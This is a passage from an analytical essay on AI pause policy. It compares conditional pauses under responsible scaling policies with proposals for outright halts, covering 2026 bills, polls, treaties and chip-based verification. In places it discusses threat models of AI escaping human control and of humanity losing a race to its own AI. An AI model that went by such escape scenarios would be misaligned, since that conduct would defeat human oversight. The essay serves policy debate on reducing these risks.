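The clearest evidence would come from a vote on a law that could force a stop. If company lobbyists told legislators that existing frameworks made the law unnecessary, and undecided members gave that as their reason for voting no, the policies would have given cover to racing. If sponsors used the same frameworks to show that the law was workable, and companies agreed to make their old promises legally binding, the policies would have laid the groundwork for regulation. Anthropic's support for a legal duty to pause on the terms it dropped in February would be particularly telling, since the law would also bind its American competitors.

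The content of new laws is a slower test. Karnofsky says he hoped company policies would be a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and expected they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. If the policies are serving as a floor, we would expect legislators to keep adding requirements that no company has volunteered to meet. Illinois's annual audits are a modest example, because Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances. If legislators instead loosen their requirements whenever companies loosen their policies, the critics will have been right about the policies' effect on legislation.

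The February rewrite, which removed the promise to pause, offers a natural experiment on whether that promise made staff and donors willing to work for Anthropic or support it. If it did, some of them should have left or withdrawn their support afterward. Counting departures would not be enough, because the Hugging Face attack and faster progress gave people other reasons to leave in the same year. But researchers could ask people who joined between 2023 and 2025 what they believed about the promise and whether they would have joined without it.

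## The defence that only conditional pauses can win agreement

Defenders of conditional pauses can admit that the policies have flaws, and even do some political harm, but still argue that nobody will accept anything stricter. Hubinger and Karnofsky both made this case in October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its first policy. Both disclosed a stake in the matter. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger wrote that he worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its RSP, though he had earlier spent three years at MIRI. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

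### The argument in four premises

Their case rests on four premises:

1. People who disagree about the risk can still agree on what to do if somebody demonstrates a danger.
2. A conditional pause costs little now, because the bill arrives only when the danger does.
3. Companies and governments can adopt a concrete demand more easily than a general one.
4. A halt now lacks support, and an incomplete one would hand the lead to less careful developers.

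Karnofsky supplied most of the argument for the first premise. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very powerful AI soon and roughly as they were doing. He wrote that if everybody shared his views, the world would pause work on larger models, the hardware for training them and important new algorithms. The pause might last for decades. Developers would take small steps forward whenever someone could show that the next one carried negligible risk of catastrophe.

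Many people did not share Karnofsky's views. Some thought the risks far-fetched or distant. Others expected safety work to keep up, perhaps with help from more advanced models. A third group thought the risks small and cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Karnofsky thought all of them could support stopping under certain conditions. People who accept some conditions can still believe that others would justify a pause, so he hoped a coalition could start with an agreed list and lengthen it later.

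The second premise is mainly Hubinger's. He argued that companies and governments give up possible future gains much more readily than gains they already have. The strictest parts of an RSP apply only to future models, so a company can accept them without losing a product. People who doubt that current methods will ever produce very powerful AI can also accept these terms, because if they are right, no model will reach the threshold and the restrictions will never apply.

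Hubinger was also the main advocate of the third defence. He complained that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, and that nobody really wanted the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter. By contrast, he argued, an official could act on a request to enact an RSP. He expected early successes to lead to later ones, much as American presidents who win votes in Congress tend to gain influence. Once about 80% of companies had made commitments, he thought, governments would find it easy to impose the same rules on the rest.

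He argued that supporters of a pause who had a condition in mind for ending it could ask companies to write that condition into their RSPs. Those without one wanted an indefinite stop, which he sympathised with but did not think was "(yet)" realistic. Even for a full stop, he thought the best route was an RSP whose thresholds were practically impossible to meet.

The last premise combines Hubinger's judgement that a stop was unrealistic with Karnofsky's worry about partial pauses. A campaign for a halt might persuade only some countries, in which case researchers could move elsewhere. It might produce a ban on large training runs while work on algorithms continued, so that progress jumped when the ban ended. If enforcement depended on trust, only careful developers would stop. Still, Karnofsky thought an American law that froze training at its current scale would probably do good, even with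 weak enforcement at first, if it had broad public support. He opposed a freeze by executive order that the next president would probably cancel. He held both opinions with little confidence.

### Problems with the premises

People can agree on the form of a rule and still disagree about its condition. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Both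 Anthropic and its critics want the government to be able to block dangerous models, but they disagree about which models are dangerous and how much proof the government needs. Hubinger's own remark about impossible thresholds also illustrates that a conditional rule can amount to a halt or to almost nothing, depending on its numbers.

The second premise explains why companies sign these policies, but it also implies that companies will abandon them. In the earlier example of the commitment problem, a company lost 10 units by stopping and 3 by revising its promise. Suppose that when the managers made the promise, they saw a 30% chance of having to stop and counted a distant loss at half its value. The expected loss then seemed to them to be 0.3 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.5 units, which a modest gain in reputation would have offset. When they have to stop, they face the full loss of 10 units, which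 is more than the 3 they would lose by revising the promise. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause fits this pattern.

Hubinger's forecast about companies did better than sceptics expected. In early 2025 a reviewer of his post doubted that 80% of companies would have a reasonable RSP in time to matter. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of that year, though several of the frameworks contained no promise to stop development. The reviewer also thought the post's title was wrong about voluntary RSPs but could be roughly right about RSPs that governments enforce, perhaps internationally. Hubinger answered that government action was already the second step of his plan. So far, governments have mostly required companies to publish information rather than to stop development.

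The third premise is also somewhat weaker now that advocates of a halt have detailed proposals. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes one from a working group led by the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group asked whether a pause could last at least a decade if world leaders wanted one, provided that others paused too or that inspectors would catch cheats reasonably soon. They concluded that it could, if chipmakers stopped producing chips suitable for training and gradually replaced existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. The group did not assess whether leaders are willing, so the defence now rests on the claim that they are not.

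The argument about losing the lead applies only to a stop that some developers ignore. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to experts, no company could credibly slow down alone without the risk of losing ground to less cautious rivals. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker adds that careful companies need a lead to be able to take precautions, and that trailing companies would catch up if the leaders paused (Decker, 2026). The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, *Three Points on AI Safety*, though he says his views are independent.

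Neither argument counts against a halt that all the leading developers observe. The defence therefore depends on two claims: that a partial halt would do harm, and that a general one cannot be achieved.

Some pessimists reject seeking AI companies' agreement at all. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns governments against plans that need Sam Altman's consent, because the heads of AI companies will probably object loudly to any plan that would work. On this view, a proposal that companies readily accept probably would not work. But governments would still have to agree, and Hubinger and Karnofsky doubted that they would.

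### Alexander's Plan A and Plan C

Three years later, in the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the argument a new form. His *Against SURA* criticises a strategy he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to his definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, supporters of SURA believe that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals carry on, that employees who take it seriously should quit, and that a country that does should ban or heavily restrict AI whatever other countries do.

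Alexander divides the alternatives into Plan A, which covers any plan that works towards a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else and so describes what careful people should do if Plan A fails. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarises Plan C as a sequence in which the companies that care about alignment first widen their lead, then pause together when their AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. During the pause they concentrate on making one system safe, and they release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up.

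According to Mowshowitz, Alexander considers Plan A the better plan but expects it to fail, so he thinks much of the remaining hope lies in Plan C. Alexander argues that if careful companies and researchers stopped now, they would give up the lead that Plan C depends on and make a global pause less likely.

Plan C contains a conditional pause with a very late trigger. Its nearest written equivalent is Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead. The companies would have to recognise the critical moment from the same ambiguous tests they have struggled with so far, and their pause could last only as long as their lead. A lead of a few months would give them only that long to solve a problem that pessimists think could take decades.

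Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A will probably fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look. He argues that the world should prepare for both plans, but that this doesn't mean every person or group should. Some can campaign for companies to stop while others prepare in case they don't. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure.

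Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks it is much the same as an openly nationalist case for racing, since in both a group decides that it is the good side and must therefore build dangerous AI first. He would prefer a rule that still worked well if everybody followed it. He also says that AI thinkers around San Francisco have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. He claims only medium confidence in any of this.

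His criticism bears on whether conditional pauses can win agreement. Karnofsky recommended them in 2023 because sceptics, optimists and nationalists could all accept them. Plan C needs the consent of only a few leading companies and gives everyone else a reason to speed up.

In reply, Alexander said that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one, but he would not ask the better side in a conflict to surrender, any more than he would ask Ukraine to stop fighting or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this reply and instead imagines drug cartels that plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a citizens' militia that plans to overthrow it first, arrest the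 cartels and restore democracy. If the government defeated the cartels, it would be unlikely to reward the militia.

Which comparison fits depends on how dangerous the careful company's own AI would be. Suppose that catastrophe follows with probability a if the careful company builds powerful AI first, and with a higher probability b if a rival does. Suppose also that a global halt would prevent catastrophe, and that it can happen only if the careful company stops first. If stopping brings about a global halt with probability x, the company should stop when

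x > 1 − a/b

For illustration, if a is 60% and b is 80%, a stop is worthwhile only if it has more than a 25% chance of leading to a global halt. If a is 95% and b is 98%, a chance of just over 3% is enough. People who agree about the politics can therefore disagree about stopping, since Alexander thinks the careful companies could make a large difference and a pessimist thinks they would make a small one.

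### Irving on ambiguous evidence

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disputes the assumption that companies will accept a conditional pause more easily than an unconditional one. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving says that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In the version Irving considers better, a company would stop frontier training on its own terms, move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resume if nobody followed.

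A company that stops in this way has to make one decision, but one that promises to stop if its rivals would also stop has to judge what they will do while they try to judge what it will do. The evidence will be ambiguous, and Irving points out that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

He discusses a condition about rivals, but the difficulty also applies to capability thresholds, as Anthropic's borderline result on automated research showed. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed clearer events, which fits Irving's account of what prompts companies to act.

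His argument undermines the inference that a company willing to sign a conditional pause will readily stop when the time comes. A conditional pause needs agreement twice, first on the rule and then on whether the condition holds, and the second agreement may be harder to get. His argument does not show that a halt is easier to obtain, since stopping now costs a company money right away, while signing a conditional promise costs almost nothing.

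### Polls and ballots

Opinion polls from the autumn of 2026 show that most Americans are uneasy about the speed of AI development. In *Trump and AI* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Of these voters, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation, with a margin of error of 4 points. Republicans chose safety almost as often as Democrats, at 73% against 80%.

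Other pollsters asked whether AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC survey, 64% of American adults said it was, and respondents had little confidence in either party to manage AI (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In another poll, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026).

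The question closest to a halt was about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building it, which makes it hard to maintain that the public would reject a prohibition. But someone can oppose superintelligence and still want better models next year, so the result does not establish support for stopping all frontier development now. None of these questions included possible downsides, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead, or compared a halt with a conditional pause, which is the comparison needed to support the defence.

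Ballots are a harder test than polls because votes have consequences. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opponents in these campaigns talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A resident who votes against a noisy building nearby may use AI every day and have no opinion on whether it could escape control, and a company that loses a vote in one town can look for another. The ballots don't measure support for a halt, but they are evidence against the general claim that voters will restrict the industry only after someone has demonstrated a catastrophic danger. Voters accepted an immediate restriction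 for local reasons, which suggests that a campaign for a halt might find allies outside the debate over extinction.

### The bills before Congress

Legislators have so far chosen conditions over a halt. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

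| Proposal | Main requirements | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluation by independent organisations and a licence for each advanced model | Any release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies and binding safety standards | Unacceptably dangerous releases and, through limits on growth, some development |

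The SAFE AI Act would not stop frontier development now, and its sponsors describe its powers in the language of conditional pauses. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, says that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before a system goes into wide use. Maloy's phrasing puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Jacobs's suggests that the government would have to find a danger first. The difference could decide most cases, since many may fall in a grey zone where neither safety nor danger can be shown.

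The SAFE AI Act would also go beyond a conditional pause by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. If the final text did not restrict how low the limits could go, a determined regulator might bring growth close to zero. That would resemble Hubinger's route to a full stop, which is to set conditions that nobody can meet. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency powers would begin almost at once.

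Conditional rules do not yet have broad agreement. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act of July, which was led by two Republicans and meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Jay Obernolte, the original sponsor, has not formally joined it, though talks continue. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor.

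The executive branch has moved faster. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to approving releases, and that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This is better evidence for the defence than any bill, because an administration that wants to lead in AI has accepted checks on particular models but not a general stop.

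Advocacy groups have mostly asked for conditions too. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate to demand binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories wrote that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", but they did not ask for a halt, which the Future of Life Institute had called for in 2023. They described their requests as a minimum. The letter supports Karnofsky's first premise, since these groups agreed on the requests despite having little else in common.

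### Agreements between countries

International agreements have been weaker than conditional pauses. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared warnings of serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Without such limits, the agreement contains no condition that could trigger a pause. Even so, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign it, and neither did Google or Meta.

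Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain under human control, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. An incident channel could help with either a conditional pause or a halt, because both governments would need to learn about dangers and violations. Neither government has publicly committed to stop at any threshold, so the talks do not yet show that a conditional pause is easier to negotiate than a halt.

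Many observers consider the second hopeless. A columnist at Semafor wrote in July that an earlier proposal called Plan A, from which Alexander took his label, read "a bit like a fairy tale" because it needed world leaders to put aside politics and greed. The same complaint applies to any binding international conditional pause. Each country would have to trust the others to test honestly and to stop when the results were bad. Inspectors can probably verify more easily that a data centre is idle than that a model falls below a threshold.

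### Two readings of the years since 2023

The bills of late 2026 fit Karnofsky's view that weak political will is an even bigger obstacle to a halt than to conditional rules. When interest in regulation rose sharply, legislators proposed evaluations and powers to block particular models.

In Habryka's view, the effort spent on conditions helped keep political will weak. A commenter on Karnofsky's 2023 essay had warned of this, writing that the British government wanted something substantial to show voters and that a weak offer from companies might use up attention that could have gone to a stronger one. Other critics at the time objected to people who wanted a halt but publicly asked only for what they considered feasible, though Karnofsky had stated his own preference openly.

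Silence of this kind can make a halt look less popular than it is. If a hundred experts want a halt, but each will say so only after thirty others have, nobody speaks, and they all correctly see no visible support. That absence is poor evidence of what would happen if they spoke.

The events of 2026 do not fully support either reading. Interest in strong rules grew after the Hugging Face attack and a visible acceleration in AI, which suggests that events mattered more than anything advocates had requested. That weakens both Habryka's explanation for the earlier lack of will and Hubinger's hope that early wins would build influence. But the first federal proposal to limit the growth of capabilities appeared in November, two months after Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible, had publicly asked for pacing. The timing does not prove that his request caused the proposal. If legislators follow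 the lead of prominent insiders, however, asking only for conditional pauses in 2023 set back the case for stronger limits, even if only slightly while so few legislators were listening.

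## Stopping first and setting conditions for restarting

Most proposals for a halt also set conditions, but for restarting. A conditional pause can have restart conditions too, though they matter only after a model has failed a test. Under GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* scheme, if a developer's model fails, that developer pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work when they hear about it. They resume once they have studied the danger, put precautions in place and reached specified safety thresholds.

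### Four proposals

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold that regulators commonly use. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable.

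Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for lifting these limits. They suggest several years of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. This could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

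The Future of Life Institute launched its second, much shorter statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

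The statement covers only superintelligence, so companies could keep building stronger models below that level, and someone would have to decide which models come too close to it. The MIRI draft avoids this by forbidding anything that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return is.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. In Lifland's view, American negotiators should then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. Development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and even then it should go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

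Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and expects little from shorter delays. Forecasts by Lifland's group suggest that waiting 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research would postpone full automation of that research by about two months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, though press reports described the six-week delay as a delayed release. Other research continued, and Lifland's group estimates that the delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

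Irving favours a pause by a single company, which could stop only its frontier training runs or small-scale capabilities research as well. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals, and could tighten the terms later so that other companies and countries could join. If they did not follow, it would resume training.

| Proposal | Default | Who must prove what | Who judges | What ends the stop |
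|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | Work continues | Depends on the policy: testers must show danger, or the developer must rule it out | Usually the developer | Adequate safeguards |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and frontier research stop | Those who want to restart must show that alignment methods work | A council led by the US and China | Conditions that governments would settle |
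| Future of Life Institute | Nobody builds superintelligence | Those who want to build it must show that it is safe and controllable | Scientists and the public | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Lifland | AI research and development stops | Those who want to restart must show that it is safe, or that China will not agree | Governments, in practice | Confidence in safety, or failed talks |
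| Irving | One company stops frontier training | Nobody has to prove a danger | The company | Rivals' failure to follow |

The MIRI draft and the statement make safety the main condition for restarting. Under Lifland's and Irving's plans, work could also resume because rivals refused to stop, even if nobody had learned how to make AI safe. That makes these plans easier for a company or country to accept, but a government that wanted to restart could decide that China was not negotiating seriously, just as a company under pressure can decide that a model falls below a threshold.

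### An example with 100 models

In practice, the defaults differ in how they treat unclear cases. Suppose, for illustration, that developers propose 100 models, 10 of which would cause a catastrophe. Tests correctly settle half the cases in each group, identifying 5 dangerous models and clearing 45 safe ones. Results for the other 5 dangerous and 45 safe models are inconclusive.

| Rule | Dangerous models that go ahead | Safe models held back |
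|---|---|---|
| Proceed when tests are inconclusive | 5 | 0 |
| Stop when tests are inconclusive | 0 | 45 |
| Stop all 100 | 0 | 90 |

Stopping on inconclusive results prevents 5 catastrophes but causes 45 needless delays, so it is better if one catastrophe is worse than nine delays. A strict conditional pause would stop on inconclusive results, as Anthropic's old policy did on paper. A full halt would also hold back the 45 models that the tests cleared, which has no benefit if the tests are always right. But if the tests wrongly cleared one dangerous model, a full halt would prevent one more catastrophe and cause 45 more delays. Pessimists think such errors are likely and would accept the extra delays.

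Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, estimates in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, pose an existential risk to civilisation of about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, delaying it by a year adds about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, so one catastrophe outweighs about 1,000 such delays. Stopping would then be better if more than about one in 1,000 unclear models were catastrophic, and in the example one in ten is.

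The calculation is less favourable to stopping if only people now alive count. Carlsmith puts their average risk of death at about 0.75% a year. If superintelligence could save them all, stopping for a year would be worthwhile only if at least about 1 in 130 unclear models were catastrophic. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, on this narrower view, a pause should last a few years at most. Carlsmith thinks ignoring future generations would be a glaring moral omission.

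The example treats the models as separate cases, but delaying one also delays its successors, and humanity can go extinct only once. It also ignores what people might learn during a delay, including how to build better tests. Most importantly, it leaves out rivals. If a rival builds an equally dangerous model whenever the careful developer stops, stopping prevents no catastrophes and still causes 45 delays. If there is a 10% chance that rivals will stop too, stopping prevents half a catastrophe on average, so one catastrophe would have to be worse than 90 delays for stopping to be worthwhile.

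### How safe is safe enough to restart

Carlsmith thinks that a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would delay superintelligence for several years. But he criticises advocates who would wait for formal proof of safety or near-total agreement. Since waiting has downsides, he argues, the decision to wait should depend on how much each extra year reduces the risk. On his figures, another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of extra alignment research to pass that test quite easily.

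Following this rule can mean restarting while AI is still very dangerous. Suppose the risk starts at 40%, falls by 5 percentage points in the first year, and falls by half as much in each year after that. In the fourth year it falls by less than 1 percentage point, to about 31%. Even someone who kept waiting as long as each year cut the risk by more than 0.1 points would restart after six years, with the risk at about 30%. A pessimist would find restarting at that level of risk absurd. Carlsmith accepts that the costs of waiting could come to outweigh the benefits while significant risk remained.

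The two sides assume different alternatives. If humanity will eventually build superintelligence and further waiting won't help, it might as well start now. But slow progress now does not rule out a later breakthrough, and a pessimist may prefer never to build it. Some want to use a long halt to raise human intelligence so that more capable researchers can work on alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, so a rule based only on the next year could end the halt too early.

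### Whether a halt would ever end

Some people fear that development would never restart. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI advances because hardware improves and investors keep spending more. The investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and research. Only better hardware would then move the field forward. The post describes never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate existential risk.

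Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, is baffled by the worry that a halt might become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares it to meeting a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. Grace also asks why the present generation should run a huge risk to keep later generations from making the decision. Grace sees the stakes of stopping too much as tiny compared with those of stopping too little.

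Grace's reply is persuasive about a slump in investment, because improving hardware would make powerful AI cheaper to build and somebody would probably try again. The reply is less persuasive about a treaty that bans research, since officials would have good reason to preserve it. Some supporters would also be happy for the ban to last. Alexander's preferred plan in *Against SURA* (2026) includes the option to "fortify" a pause so that it can continue indefinitely.

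A halt could also prevent the research needed to end it. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, and that alignment research was poor before 2020, when there were no general models to study. This objection is weaker now because researchers could spend years studying existing models. But the MIRI draft would limit researchers to approved methods in training runs above 10²² operations, which might rule out some useful experiments. Carlsmith thinks a halt should make room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, because human researchers are scarce and slow.

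### Rivals who carry on

A halt by one country works only until others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Amodei gives similar figures in the passage Krym quotes, saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

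Advocates of a halt often accept this. *Stop AI Now* objects that a unilateral pause "expires", probably before anyone has worked out how to make AI safe. The post adds that an American pause would also slow China's developers if they rely heavily on copying American models.

Irving's plan limits the company's loss because the company resumes if nobody follows. With rivals only a few months behind, the company could not wait long for a response, and a government might take longer than that to pass a law. The company would also have to judge whether a rival's partial slowdown counted as following, and Irving himself doubts that companies act well on ambiguous evidence.

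Carlsmith questions the assumption that each side will race whatever the other does. He imagines that your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%, and if both go slowly, it is 10%. When the rival races, you have a reason to race too. When it waits, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you should probably wait as well. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. A country that races because it assumes its rival will cheat can therefore start a race that both could have avoided.

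The conclusion depends on both countries believing the figures. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government might race whatever its rival did if it dismissed the danger. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the AI may win this race, unlike an ordinary arms race, which one side can win. That is a good reason for a government to avoid the race, if it accepts that AI could escape control.

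Many arguments about China also confuse a joint halt with a unilateral one. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a dialogue in which a supporter proposes that both countries stop training new models, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter thinks the serious worries are that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

### Whether inspectors could catch cheats

The MIRI draft relies mainly on controlling chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to check how people use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret research. Scher and colleagues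 think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Better algorithms could undermine these controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the 10²² monitoring threshold could match today's 10²⁴ run after a little over four years, so they also want to restrict research. On a similar estimate, Carlsmith calculates that a cheat with 10% of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in just over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

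Carlsmith thinks research would be much harder to police than data centres. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years despite the treaty banning such weapons, partly because nobody had an effective way to check. He also finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research frightening in itself. He guesses that a large coalition could use chip controls to prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that a halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit governments could abuse the controls, but think the present course is worse because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

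If Carlsmith is right about cheating, a permanent halt is also less likely, because a ban that begins to fail after a few years will not prevent superintelligence forever. A critic can still hold both objections by supposing that law-abiding countries would stay stopped while others continued. But under Lifland's plan, and probably under any treaty, governments would reconsider once a rival was clearly racing.

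Waiting could also make a halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop before anyone trained an AI that could automate much of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research, so a treaty signed now might already need those more invasive controls.

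Inspectors can establish that a data centre is idle without learning how its owner trains models. But when a developer asks to restart, they might need its most valuable secrets to judge whether a new model would be safe. Carlsmith points out that the United States would expect Chinese staff at an international agency to pass those secrets home. If China were also running a secret project, the review could speed that project up. A halt therefore only postpones the problem of making and judging a safety case.

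A national regulator would find this easier, because companies can show it their secrets without showing one another. Carlsmith would make it illegal to take the next potentially dangerous step until a neutral body had certified that the step met clear safety standards. He prefers a series of such approvals to one long pause followed by an unrestricted race, and compares the arrangement to a responsible scaling policy. Pessimists could accept much of this design, but they would still want work to stop before the first approval and would expect to wait a very long time for it.
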